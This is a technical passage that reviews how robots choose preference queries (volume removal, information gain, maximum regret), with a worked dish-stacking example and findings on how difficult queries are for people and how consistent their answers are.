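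Habibian and colleagues therefore measure question difficulty by the rate of "I don't know", the share of questions to which simulated users give that answer. This measure is coarse. With δ = 1, simulated users answer "I don't know" only 46% of the time even when the two trajectories are identical, and they pick one of them the other 54% of the time. All three queries in the table are close to the 46% ceiling, so the measure hardly separates them, though the gap in reward is three times as large for {A, C} as for {B, C}.

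Researchers can ask real people directly how difficult a query is. After each query, Bıyık and colleagues asked participants to rate how easy it was to choose, on a seven-point scale, and whether they could tell the options apart. *CRED* (2026), a study of query selection on physical robots, uses nearly the same rating. The two questions identify different problems. A person can easily see that A stays low and misses the stack while B goes high and stacks perfectly, but may still struggle to choose if they care about both height and stacking. This kind of query, where one option got the height right and the other got the stacking right, confused some of Habibian and colleagues' participants.

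### Measuring what the person thinks the robot knows

Understanding error needs a description of what the robot has learned that a person could plausibly have in mind. Few people think in probability distributions over weights, so Habibian and colleagues summarise the robot's belief by the behaviour it would lead to. Their summary z* contains the mean and the spread (the standard deviation) of each feature, over the trajectories that the robot would choose:

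z* = (μ, σ), where μ = mean of f(ξ_θ) and σ = standard deviation of f(ξ_θ), with θ drawn from the robot's belief.

As before, ξ_θ is the best trajectory under θ. The mean describes what the robot would do on average, and the spread describes how unsure it is about each feature.

In the dish example, after the robot hears answer B and interprets it with the ordinary logistic model, its mean estimate of the height rises from 1 to 1.48, and the spread falls from 0.82 to 0.63. Its mean estimate of the stacking error falls from 0.83 to 0.34, and the spread falls from 0.85 to 0.53. The robot now expects to carry the dishes higher and stack them better, and it is less uncertain about both.

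The person cannot see z*, so they have only a belief about what it is. Understanding error is the difference between that belief and z*. If the belief is a single guess, a simple measure of the error is the straight-line distance between the guess and z*.

The summary loses some information. A robot undecided between a low trajectory that misses the stack and a high one that stacks perfectly can have the same z* as a robot undecided between a low trajectory that stacks perfectly and a high one that misses. The mean can also describe something neither robot would do. A person could therefore guess z* exactly and still be surprised by the robot's behaviour. The distance also depends on the units, since measuring height in centimetres instead of metres would make errors about height dominate.

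Mirenzi and Admoni compare the beliefs themselves. They study a person who actively teaches the robot and has a model of what it already knows. They call the divergence between that model and the robot's actual belief teacher-model drift, and they measure it in two ways. For their mathematical analysis, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a list of candidates is

drift = Σ p(θ) × log₂[p(θ) / q(θ)],

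where p is the robot's belief and q is what the teacher thinks that belief is. The result is in bits. If answers are free of error and B rules out θ1, a teacher who missed that answer still thinks that three candidates remain when there are only two, and the drift is log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. In their simulations, where answers only reduce the belief in a candidate instead of eliminating it, they use the Earth Mover's Distance. This is the least effort needed to turn one belief into the other, counting each portion of probability multiplied by the angle it has to move.

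After the logistic update for answer B, one person might think the robot has learned nothing, while another might think it now knows the true weights θ3 for certain.

| Measure of understanding error | "It has learned nothing" | "It knows exactly what I want" |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from z* | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.30 bits | infinite |
| Earth Mover's Distance | 22 degrees | 24 degrees |

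All three measures put the overconfident person further from the truth, but by different amounts. The divergence is infinite because this person has ruled out candidates that the robot still considers possible. The Earth Mover's Distance gives a smaller penalty because θ2 is only 37 degrees from θ3.

None of these measures takes the person's true preferences into account. If the robot has learned the wrong thing and the person knows it, understanding error is zero, though regret may be large. Leaving out true preferences makes understanding error easier to measure in an experiment, because the researcher can read the robot's belief from the computer and only has to find out what the person thinks that belief is.

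In their simulations, Habibian and colleagues computed users' beliefs from an assumed rule for how people interpret questions, so the error curves show how well a method works if people follow that rule. In an online survey, real participants rated how well the robot understood each preference, from 1 (completely unsure) to 5 (fully understood). In a later experiment on sorting cups onto shelves, the researchers prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up, then asked participants to rate its knowledge of each preference on a seven-point scale. This let them check whether people gave the lowest rating to the preference the robot hadn't learned.

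Ratings can show that someone is wrong about which feature the robot is unsure of, but the size of the error is hard to measure because no particular spread in z* corresponds to a rating of 3. Ratings also give little information about what the robot has learned. A person might correctly rate the robot as sure about height without realising that it is sure of the wrong height.

Asking people whether the questions were clear provides even weaker evidence, because a person can find a question clear and still draw the wrong conclusion. Such survey items can also be hard to word. Habibian and colleagues paired a statement that the robot improved with one that it kept asking about things it seemed to know already. They left the pair out of their analysis because the answers were too inconsistent, with a reliability of 0.25 when they required more than 0.7.

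Mirenzi and Admoni had participants rate how much the robot had learned about each object's location. Before each turn in which the robot described its learning, participants also completed the sentence "The robot believes ..." in their own words. The robot estimated what the teacher thought more crudely. It assumed that people update their beliefs as it does and take in everything it tells them, so it could have failed to notice when a person misread a message.

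### Which answers are wrong when the true preferences are hidden?

Answer error is hard to measure because the researcher can record every answer but cannot directly observe the preferences that determine whether each one is right.

One solution, as with regret, is to assign the preferences, as *CRED* does in its task instructions, so that every answer has a score. But a low-scoring answer may reflect the participant's own taste. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared short clips of robot behaviour with each clip's true score displayed above it. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the lower-scoring clip, because a high-scoring motion can look clumsy or indirect. Under a strict count, these choices would be errors, although the volunteers may have reported exactly what they preferred.

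Bıyık and colleagues let people use their own preferences and, to encourage consistent answers, asked them to rank the features, described in plain language, before answering any queries. A ranking can also expose some contradictions, but it gives only the order of the features, not how much each one matters. In the dish example, people with weights θ2 and θ3 both rank stacking above height. Both prefer B to A, so choosing A would be an error for either. For the query {B, C}, however, the right answer is B under θ2 and C under θ3, so the ranking is not enough to identify an error. Ranking the features first may also influence people's answers, if those who have just put stacking first feel obliged to answer accordingly.

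Playing back the learned behaviour checks the outcome of all the answers together. Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, used a stricter version with eight people, who each made 12 comparisons while walking in a powered hip exoskeleton. They then compared the learned assistance with an altered version, in random order, and their choices remained consistent with what the algorithm had learned. However, the alterations were large, changing the peak torque by 2 newton-metres when the available settings spanned only 3. This result shows that participants preferred the learned setting to a clearly different one, but a somewhat better setting could lie nearby.

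Playback also cannot show which answers were wrong. If a person dislikes the final behaviour, the cause could be their mistakes, badly chosen questions, a missing feature or a poor planner. Even if they like it, they may have made mistakes that did not change the best trajectory.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

Repeating a question needs no assumptions about what the person wants. If someone departs from their usual answer with probability e on each occasion, independently, then

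P(same answer twice) = (1 − e)² + e².

When a question is repeated, perfectly reliable people always give the same answer, and people who guess give the same answer half the time. The person with weights θ3, who is wrong about {A, B} 40% of the time, would repeat their answer only 52% of the time.

The closest robotics evidence comes from de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*. They showed 31 people pairs of paths for a mobile robot driving past a person. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs in virtual reality, in a video from above and in a first-person video. Participants made the same choice in any two formats only 67% to 69% of the time. By the formula, 68% agreement corresponds to participants departing from their usual answer 20% of the time, or more on average if some pairs were harder than others.

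That calculation treats every changed answer as noise, which is probably too pessimistic. When people changed their answer between virtual reality and video, they tended to choose shorter, straighter paths in the video, including some that passed closer to the person. They may have wanted different things when they felt present in the room. De Heuvel and colleagues did not test this pattern statistically and never repeated a pair within the same format, so their data cannot separate the effect of the display from ordinary inconsistency.

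*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used the same format with chatbot responses instead of robot behaviour. Ten people returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had originally called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The logistic model predicts this pattern, since larger differences should produce more consistent answers, but the 59% figure is based on only 29 comparisons.

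In a much larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six comparisons twice in every session, shuffling the order of the features and the side on which each patient appeared. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same comparison changed 6% to 20% of the time on average. Changes were more common when several considerations conflicted. In an earlier study on kidney allocation, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), only 5 of 52 participants answered every repeated scenario consistently.

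These studies show that it is unrealistic to assume error-free answers, but they don't establish a single error rate for robot queries. Choosing between two patients may take more reflection than choosing between two paths, and there is no motion to misperceive. For its dataset of robot behaviour, *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) repeats the same 20 of 1,800 scenarios for every participant and gives more weight to people who answer consistently. This reduces the influence of careless participants, but also of careful ones who find the options nearly equal.

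Some procedures remove evidence of inconsistency. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026), nine people rated settings and chose between them. If someone chose the setting they had rated lower, they repeated the rating and the choice until the two agreed. A low rate of contradictions in the resulting data would therefore not measure how often people contradict themselves.

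Consistent answers can also be inaccurate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone rating chatbot responses who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Their answers would be stable but wouldn't measure what the researcher intended. Similarly, the person in the dish example who notices only height would repeat their answer to {A, B} 64% of the time, compared with 52% for someone who attends to both features, but would be wrong nearly twice as often.

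A changed answer may not be a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of psychology to argue that people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever comes to mind. Someone who had never thought about carrying height may discover on the fifth question that high trajectories make them nervous. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer considerations over time, while others changed in ways that looked random. They argue that a system should follow real changes of mind and ignore lapses of attention, but it cannot tell them apart from the choices alone.

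The standard model of robot learning cannot represent changes in a person's preferences, because it assumes one fixed θ for the whole session. One of the ten people in Habibian and colleagues' second study with a physical robot changed their preferences several times while teaching it to stack dishes. The researchers could not tell when the robot was ready to work for this person. Some of the person's early answers would look like errors if scored against their final preferences, even if each was correct when given.

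## Why can the most efficient-looking questions be the hardest to answer?

To learn from few questions, a robot should avoid those whose answers it can already predict. But an answer can be hard to predict for two reasons. The robot may have too little information about what the person wants, in which case the answer helps it learn. Or the person may have almost no preference between the options, in which case they struggle to choose and their answer is close to random.

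Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate. As far as the robot can tell, the preferred speed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. To divide this range most evenly, the robot would ask the person to choose between, say, 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would eliminate half the range, but few people could see the difference between the two speeds.

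### How does volume removal choose a question?

Volume removal means choosing the query expected to rule out the most candidate preference weights. Sadigh and colleagues used it in 2017, and so did Bıyık and Sadigh in 2018. For each possible query with two options, A and B, the robot does the following:

1. It averages the probability of answer A over all the candidates, weighted by its belief in each. The result, p_A, is its prediction that the person will answer A. The prediction for answer B is p_B = 1 − p_A.
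2. It works out how much belief each answer would remove. After answer A, the updated beliefs add up to p_A before rescaling, so the answer removes 1 − p_A of the original belief.
3. It averages the amount removed over the two answers:

volume removal score = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) = 1 − (p_A² + p_B²).

The robot then asks the query with the highest score. In the dish example, with all three candidates equally likely, the robot predicts answer A to the query {A, B} with probability 0.467 and answer B with probability 0.533. Answer A would remove 0.533 of the belief and answer B would remove 0.467, so the score is 0.498.

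This rule works very well if people never make mistakes. The score is highest when the robot considers both answers equally likely, and a correct answer then rules out half of the robot's belief. Ten such answers would leave about one thousandth of the original belief.

### Why does showing the same trajectory twice get the top score?

Suppose the robot shows trajectory A twice. Everybody picks each copy half the time, whatever their preferences, so both predictions are exactly 0.5 and the score is 0.500. The robot learns nothing from the answer, yet this score is higher than the 0.498 for {A, B} and the 0.488 for {A, C}.

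Bıyık and colleagues prove that this happens for any task and any number of options. With K options, the score is one minus the sum of the squared predicted probabilities. These probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest, at 1/K, when they are all equal. No query can therefore score above 1 − 1/K. Showing the same trajectory K times always reaches this limit, since people then pick each copy with probability 1/K.

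The problem comes from measuring the belief before rescaling it. Either answer to {A, A} multiplies the belief in every candidate by the same factor, 0.5. This halves the volume, but rescaling restores exactly the belief that the robot started with.

Volume removal nevertheless worked fairly well in practice, and Bıyık and colleagues argue that it did so because the robot failed to find the best-scoring query. A robot that composes its own trajectories usually searches by making small changes to a query until none raises its score. It can get stuck on a query that scores below the maximum but is more informative, so a better search algorithm could make volume removal's questions worse.

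Letting people say "about equal" removes the worst of the problem. With the threshold δ set to 1, people shown A twice would say "about equal" 46% of the time and pick each copy 27% of the time. Because the three answers are not equally likely, {A, A} scores 0.642, below the maximum of 0.667 for three answers. {A, B} scores 0.663, and the other two queries with distinct trajectories also score higher than {A, A}.

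### Information gain subtracts the person's own uncertainty

Information gain means choosing the query whose answer is expected to reduce the robot's uncertainty most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p),

where the sum runs over all the possibilities and p is the probability of each. Entropy is measured in bits. It is 1 bit for a fair coin, zero for a certain outcome, and 1.58 bits for three equally likely candidates. The information gain of a query is the entropy of the robot's belief before the answer, minus the expected entropy afterwards.

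In the dish example, the query {A, B} would leave an entropy of 1.28 bits if the person answered B and 1.24 bits if they answered A. Weighting these values by the chance of each answer gives an expected entropy of 1.26 bits, so the information gain is 1.58 − 1.26 = 0.32 bits.

The same number can be calculated from the answers instead of the candidates. Write a for the person's answer. Information gain is the average of log₂[P(θ | a) / P(θ)], which compares the robot's belief in a candidate after the answer with its belief before. By Bayes' rule,

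P(θ | a) / P(θ) = P(a | θ) / P(a).

Taking the average logarithm of the right-hand side gives

information gain = H(a) − E[H(a | θ)], with θ drawn from the robot's belief.

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the person's uncertainty when answering, averaged over the people the robot considers possible. A query scores highly when the robot can't predict the answer but each of those people could answer easily.

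| Query | Volume removal score | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, A} | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| {A, B} | 0.498 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| {B, C} | 0.494 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| {A, C} | 0.488 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.16 |

The robot's uncertainty is nearly the same for all four queries, so the differences in information gain come almost entirely from how uncertain the person is about their answer. Showing A twice has the lowest possible information gain, although volume removal gives it the highest possible score. Volume removal also ranks {B, C} above {A, C}, even though people find {B, C} harder to answer and the robot learns less than half as much from it.

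Volume removal and information gain differ more after the first answer. Suppose the person answers B to the query {A, B}, so that the robot's belief in the three candidates becomes 0.07, 0.55 and 0.37. A robot that uses volume removal and considers only queries with distinct trajectories will next ask {B, C}, which scores 0.498 against 0.405 for {A, B}. But {B, C} has an information gain of only 0.04 bits, and it is the hardest of the three queries for the person with weights θ3, who gets it wrong 45% of the time. A robot using information gain would instead repeat {A, B}, which has a gain of 0.16 bits.

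Asking the same question twice in a row makes sense only because the model treats the two answers as independent. A real person would probably remember their first answer and repeat it, so the robot would learn very little from asking again.

If people never made mistakes, the second term would be zero. Both methods would then choose the query with the most evenly balanced predictions, so information gain improves on volume removal only when answers are noisy. Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal, since both use only the probability of each answer under each sampled candidate.

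Both methods choose one query at a time, because finding the best sequence is computationally intractable. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues stated a theorem that choosing one at a time by information gain is nearly as good as following the best sequence, but they dropped this claim from the 2020 journal version. Such a guarantee requires that no answer can make a later question more valuable. Information gain lacks this property, so the case for it rests on its logic and on experiments. Volume removal does have a guarantee, but only for the volume removed before rescaling, which {A, A} maximises.

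### How much did information gain help simulated users?

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods in four simulated environments. One was an abstract system with six state variables and three controls. In the others, a car drove beside another vehicle, a robot tossed a capsule-shaped object into baskets, and a Fetch robot reached for a goal among obstacles. The 100 simulated users had randomly drawn preference weights and answered according to the logistic choice model, with and without an "about equal" option. To save time, the robot chose its queries from a fixed set of 500,000 random pairs of trajectories.

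The experiments measured learning by alignment, averaged over 100 candidates drawn from the robot's belief. Alignment rose significantly faster with information gain in all four environments, whether or not people could answer "about equal". In three of the environments, the robot also composed its own trajectories instead of using a fixed set of queries, and information gain was still better.

The simulated users also made fewer mistakes. The counts below are averages per user.

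| Environment | Wrong answers when forced to choose: volume removal | Wrong answers when forced to choose: information gain | Wrong / "about equal" answers: volume removal | Wrong / "about equal" answers: information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract system | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 / 11.4 | 1.1 / 6.3 |
| Driving | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 / 11.0 | 1.7 / 9.0 |
| Tossing | 5.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 / 10.7 | 1.3 / 8.8 |
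| Reaching | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.1 / 11.3 | 1.6 / 9.1 |

When users had to choose a trajectory, information gain cut the number of wrong answers by 31% to 53%. The reduction was largest in the early queries, when the robot has the most to learn.

The "about equal" option cut wrong answers further and sped up learning under both methods. Learning was faster partly because there were fewer mistakes and partly because the "about equal" answers were themselves informative. When the researchers made the robot ignore those answers, it learned more slowly in three of the four environments. The option also helped when the robot had to learn both the weights and each user's threshold δ, the smallest difference the user could notice. In that test, each user's δ was a random number between 0 and 2.

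These simulations favour information gain in one respect. The robot predicted which questions would be easy using the same logistic formula that generated the simulated users' answers. A robot that wrongly predicted what people find easy would benefit less. The researchers acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of the person.

The simulations also did not measure regret, which can stay high even when alignment improves. Both methods are designed to learn the weights, whereas maximum-regret queries are designed to prevent serious mistakes in the robot's behaviour.

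### Did real people find the questions easier?

In the user studies, 15 people answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 answered questions about a physical Fetch robot. Each participant saw 30 questions per task, 15 chosen by each method, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen which. For every question, they had to pick one of two trajectories.

Participants rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs of trajectories that participants could not tell apart. Information gain largely avoided such pairs, and this difference was significant in the driving and tossing tasks.

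After those two tasks, participants watched one trajectory for each method, based on what the robot had learned through it. They significantly preferred the one from information gain. The researchers left the physical robot out of this comparison because planning its best trajectory would have taken too much computation.

The final comparison is the closest this work came to measuring regret with real people. It supports the view that information gain led to better behaviour, not just more accurate weights. But it only ranks two trajectories against each other, so both could have been far from what the person wanted.

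In another study by Bıyık and colleagues, described in the 2020 journal article, 15 people gave a robot arm one demonstration and then answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal. One participant had trouble working out what the robot was asking in its comparisons, and wanted it to point out, for example, which trajectory avoided collisions better. Several also complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for the robot to compose each question.

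Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) built on these results in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, which develops ways to choose several questions at once. They adopted information gain, citing its consistently better results and the failures of volume removal.

### Why do information-gain questions get harder over time?

The 2019 experiments show that information-gain questions are easier to answer than volume-removal questions, but not necessarily easy. Simulated users still gave between 6 and 9 "about equal" answers on average with information gain, and they made only slightly fewer errors than with random questions.

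Habibian and colleagues found a less favourable result for information-gain questions in 2021. They simulated 100 users who each answered 20 questions, in a robot-arm task and a self-driving-car task, and measured difficulty by the share of "I don't know" answers. Random questions stayed quite easy, but information-gain questions grew harder as the robot learned and became harder than random ones. The 2019 comparison with random questions used different tasks and also counted wrong answers, which may explain part of the difference.

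Questions get harder because the robot's remaining candidates become more alike. A question is informative only if some of these candidates disagree about the answer. Suppose that A is better than B under the weights θ, but no better under another candidate θ′. Then

A's advantage under θ ≤ ‖θ − θ′‖ × ‖f(A) − f(B)‖.

The first factor is the distance between the two candidates, and the second is the distance between the features of the two trajectories. As the candidates move closer together, the largest advantage either option can have shrinks.

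At the start of the dish example, θ1 and θ2 are 90 degrees apart. People with either set of weights see a difference in reward of 2 between A and B, so they answer wrongly only 12% of the time. If the robot had narrowed its belief to two equally likely candidates just 5 degrees apart, any question the candidates disagreed about would involve a difference in reward of at most 0.25, because no two trajectories in the example have features more than 2.83 apart. A person with either set of weights would answer such a question wrongly at least 44% of the time. Even the best possible question would give the robot less than 0.003 bits of information.

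Random questions do not become harder in this way, since the robot doesn't choose them for having answers that are hard to predict. In most random pairs, one trajectory is clearly better, and the person can easily say which. But a robot that has already learned a lot can usually predict that answer, so it learns little from asking. In the simulations by Habibian and colleagues, regret fell faster with information-gain questions than with random ones, even though the information-gain questions were harder to answer.

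Subtracting the person's uncertainty makes the robot choose the easiest of equally informative questions, but near the end of a session there may be no informative question that is also easy. The robot can then stop asking, and the 2019 paper includes a rule for stopping when an answer isn't worth the effort of getting it.

An information-gain question can also be hard from the start for two other reasons. First, the robot averages the question's difficulty over every kind of person it might be asking. In the dish example, {A, B} is the most informative query because people with weights θ1 or θ2 find it easy, but the actual person has weights θ3 and gets it wrong 40% of the time.

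The model also leaves out the effort of weighing height against stacking, because it measures difficulty only by the difference in reward. As possible remedies, Bıyık and colleagues suggest giving the person's uncertainty extra weight in the formula or favouring queries whose options differ mainly in one feature. In a study by Habibian and colleagues with a physical robot, ten participants rated questions chosen purely for information gain as harder than questions chosen partly to reveal what the robot had learned.

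### Can two options be too different?

According to the bound on A's advantage, the robot could make its questions easier by showing more extreme trajectories, since the difference in reward can grow with the distance between them. This fits the logistic model, which assumes that people keep getting more reliable as the difference grows. But Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that very different options are also hard to compare, because they have too little in common.

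Their choice model describes a person by an ideal point and assumes that they prefer whichever option is closer to it. Write d_A and d_B for the squared distances from the ideal point to the two options. The probability of answer A is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), where

x = (d_B − d_A) / (σ × √(d_A² + d_B²)).

σ sets how noisy the answers are. The denominator grows when both options are far from the ideal point, so the same difference between them has less effect on the answer.

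Suppose a person wants the dishes 10 centimetres to the right of where the robot thinks they should go. The robot shows two options at equal distances to the left and right of its guess. With σ = 0.3, the person picks the better option 71% of the time if each is 1 centimetre from the guess, 97% at 10 centimetres, and 71% again at 100 centimetres. Under the standard model with constant noise, the widest pair would get the most reliable answers.

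Nadagouda and colleagues combine this model with information gain, but they calculate a good query directly instead of searching through a large set. They place the midpoint of the two options at the robot's average estimate, so that the robot cannot predict the answer. They then separate the options in the direction where the robot is most uncertain and search for the best distance between them. In a rough version, each option's distance from the midpoint equals the overall spread of the robot's belief, so the options move closer together as the robot learns.

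Unlike the logistic model, the new model predicts the same error rate when this narrowing shrinks all distances by the same factor, because its noise is proportional to squared distance. If the person's ideal point were 1 millimetre from the robot's guess, and the options were 1 millimetre to either side, it would still predict 97% correct answers. The model sets no lower limit on the differences a person can notice, so it probably underestimates how hard the last questions are.

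In these 2026 experiments, the baseline robot still used information gain, searching a set of candidate queries for the most informative one. In five trials of 100 queries each on synthetic data, calculating queries directly beat choosing them at random. It also beat an earlier method of direct calculation when answers were noisy, although that method was not designed for the new choice model. In tests with stored human judgements of text summaries, the robot could ask only about existing pairs. An approximate version predicted preferences about as well as the full search there and took much less time.

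In the robotics experiment, a simulated wheeled robot following a curved path had to learn three controller settings, which determine how strongly it corrects errors in position and heading. A program compared two sets of settings at a time by how far the robot strayed from the path, and its answers were less reliable when the results were similar. Calculating queries directly gave the lowest tracking error in every test, although the full search sometimes did equally well.

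These results support the new method as a faster way to find informative queries, but they provide little evidence on whether it makes questions easier for people. No live participants answered questions or rated their difficulty. The program in the robotics experiment also became more reliable as the difference in tracking error grew, so that experiment did not test the idea that people struggle with very different options.

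## Should questions target the preferences or the behaviour that follows from them?

A robot that uses information gain chooses the questions it expects to reveal the most about the preference weights. But the person cares about what the robot does, and many different weights lead to the same behaviour. A question can therefore reveal a lot about the weights without changing the robot's behaviour.

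Suppose the robot in the dish example has narrowed its belief to two equally likely candidates, the true weights θ3 = (−0.6, −0.8) and θ4 = (−0.8, −0.6), under which the person cares slightly more about height than about stacking. The best trajectory is C under both, so the robot's regret is already zero. But a person with weights θ3 would prefer B to A by 0.4, and a person with weights θ4 would prefer A to B by the same amount. The query {A, B} therefore still has an information gain of 0.03 bits, and a robot that chose queries by information gain alone would keep asking it.

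Wilde and colleagues argued in 2020 that the robot should choose questions by how much they matter for its behaviour. To find out whether two candidate sets of weights lead to the same behaviour, the robot needs a planner that can find the best trajectory for any weights, whereas calculating information gain requires only the features of the trajectories it might show.

The argument also depends on where the robot will work next. If a new shelf blocked C, a person with weights θ3 would want B and a person with weights θ4 would want A, and the wrong choice would lead to a regret of 0.4 in either case. The question would therefore have been worth asking if the robot were going to work in a kitchen with that shelf, even though it was useless in the first kitchen.

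### An earlier approach: planning for the worst case

The idea of learning only as much as good behaviour requires predates the robotics work on comparisons. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-Based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, considered a program that is given only a range for each reward. The program chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all the rewards still possible. It then asks whether a particular reward is above a certain value, picking questions that should lower this worst-case regret.

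In their experiments, Regan and Boutilier found near-optimal policies without precisely specifying the whole reward function. A program that always asked about the reward with the widest remaining range could learn more about the person but take longer to behave well, if many of its questions were about rewards that hardly affect the best policy.

These questions require people to judge rewards as numbers, a requirement that later led roboticists to prefer comparisons. Planning also takes a lot of computation. A follow-up, *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, reduces the computation by considering only policies that are best for at least one possible reward. The maximum-regret algorithm applies the same restriction to trajectories.

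### How does the maximum-regret algorithm choose a question?

The robot in the algorithm of Wilde and colleagues does the following:

1. It samples a set of candidate weights and finds the best trajectory for each. It does this once, before the first question.
2. For every pair of candidates, it calculates how bad each one's best trajectory would be for a person with the other's weights, and adds the two regrets.
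3. It multiplies this sum by its belief in each of the two candidates.
4. It shows the person the two best trajectories from the highest-scoring pair.
5. It updates its belief and returns to step 2.

After the last question, the robot acts on the average weights. With b for the robot's belief and ξ_θ for the best trajectory under θ, the score of a pair is

b(θ) × b(θ′) × ([R(ξ_θ, θ) − R(ξ_θ′, θ)] + [R(ξ_θ′, θ′) − R(ξ_θ, θ′)]).

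This version uses reward differences, as Ellis and colleagues do when they restate the method. The original uses ratios of costs.

In the dish example, candidate θ1 leads to A and θ2 leads to B. A person with weights θ1 would lose 2 if the robot chose B, and a person with weights θ2 would lose 2 if it chose A, so {A, B} scores 2.0 + 2.0 = 4.0 before the discount for belief. The query {A, C} scores 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6, and {B, C} scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Since all three candidates are equally likely at first, the discount does not change the order, and the robot asks about A and B.

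If the person answers B, the discounted scores become 0.16 for {A, B}, 0.14 for {B, C} and 0.04 for {A, C}, so the robot repeats its question, as it would with information gain. A second answer of B makes θ1 so unlikely that the score for {A, B} drops to 0.03, and the robot moves on to {B, C}, which scores 0.15. With information gain, it would ask about A and B a third time. People with weights θ2 answer B more reliably than people with weights θ3, so the answer still helps to distinguish θ2 from θ3, even though neither would lead the robot to choose A.

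The maximum-regret score for the pair θ3 and θ4 is zero because both candidates lead to C. A robot left with only those two would have nothing more to ask in this kitchen.

An earlier method from the same research group grouped together weights that share a best trajectory, then tried to rule out as many groups as possible. This also ignores differences that don't affect behaviour, but it treats every group alike. It made slow progress when no question could rule out more than a few groups. Maximum regret accounts for how much the difference between two groups would matter to the person.

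### Did simulated robots behave better?

Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with information gain in three simulated tasks, with 10 questions per run and 200 runs per task. They judged the results by the error in the weights and by path error, which is the extra cost of the robot's path as a share of the lowest possible cost.

In the simple driving task, which has four features, the two methods performed about equally. Maximum regret gave lower path errors between the second and eighth questions, and information gain was slightly ahead at the end. Information gain also learned the weights more accurately, but this did little to improve the driving.

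The second task added features such as acceleration and the closest approach to the other car. The robot that used information gain improved faster at first but made little progress after the sixth question. After 10 questions, its median path error was about 0.05, and a quarter of the runs still had an error of roughly 0.2 or worse. With maximum regret, both the mean and median errors were close to zero after eight questions.

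The difference was largest for the mobile robot, which had to learn 19 weights, one for each of 18 marked areas in a building and one for travel time. The two methods learned the weights equally badly. Yet with maximum regret, nearly every run had found the right path after five questions. With information gain, the median error reached zero only at the eighth question, when the mean was still about 0.15. Most of the 19 weights make no difference to any given journey, so the robot doesn't need to learn them to find the right path.

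These results are more convincing because the maximum-regret robot had an inaccurate model of its users. It assumed that people choose the better option 85% of the time, however large the difference between the options. The simulated users followed the logistic formula, which the robot it was compared with also used.

### Why do large regrets make easy questions?

The simulated users were also more likely to answer the maximum-regret questions correctly in both driving tasks. Their mean probability of a correct answer was 0.94 with maximum regret and 0.84 with information gain in the simple driving task, and 0.96 and 0.92 in the harder one. In the mobile-robot task, it was 0.99 with both methods.

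The algorithm's score favours questions with a clear answer, even though it doesn't account for the person's uncertainty. If the person's true weights are one of the two candidates behind a question, the regret of the other candidate's trajectory equals the difference in reward between the two options. For {A, B}, this difference is 2 for people with weights θ1 or θ2, who answer correctly 88% of the time. For {B, C}, it is 0.5 for people with weights θ2, who answer correctly 62% of the time, and 0.2 for people with weights θ3, who answer correctly 55% of the time.

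This reasoning does not cover people whose weights match neither candidate, such as the person with weights θ3 answering {A, B}. A high total can also come from two very unequal regrets, since a score of 4.0 could be the sum of 3.9 and 0.1. When the likely candidates lead to similar behaviour, even the highest-scoring question is hard to answer. In the simple driving task, the chance of a correct answer dipped at the fourth, eighth and tenth questions, which the researchers interpret as a sign that learning was nearly complete.

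The two methods also chose from different pools of questions in the driving tasks. The information-gain robot had 500,000 random pairs of trajectories, while the maximum-regret robot had 40,000 pairs made from the best trajectories for 200 sets of weights. Pairs of these best trajectories may make better questions than random pairs, whichever score the robot uses. Wilde and colleagues say in a footnote that giving the information-gain robot the best trajectories did not change the results, but they give no figures.

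The mobile-robot task is better evidence on this point. Random paths worked so badly there that the researchers gave both robots the same pool of between 5 and 32 paths. Maximum regret still found the right behaviour sooner, but because both methods were at 0.99, the task can't show whether maximum regret's questions are easier. No real people answered questions in any of the three tasks, and the researchers call for a user study.

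Real people might also notice whether the options are good. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out that a robot is most uncertain about an answer when all the options have the same reward under its current estimate, and that reward can be low. A person who answers information-gain questions may therefore see no improvement in the options while the robot's belief becomes more accurate. With maximum regret, every option is the best trajectory for some candidate, and the discount for belief favours likely candidates.

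### Can the robot ignore irrelevant differences without a planner?

Ellis and colleagues accept the case against learning every weight but object to maximum regret's need for a planner. Their generalised acquisition function, a rule for scoring questions, lets the designer decide which differences between rewards matter. The designer supplies a measure f(θ, θ′) of how alike two rewards are for the purpose at hand. The robot then chooses the question after which two candidates drawn at random from its updated belief should be most alike, on average over the possible answers:

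score = E[f(θ, θ′)], with θ and θ′ drawn from the belief after the answer.

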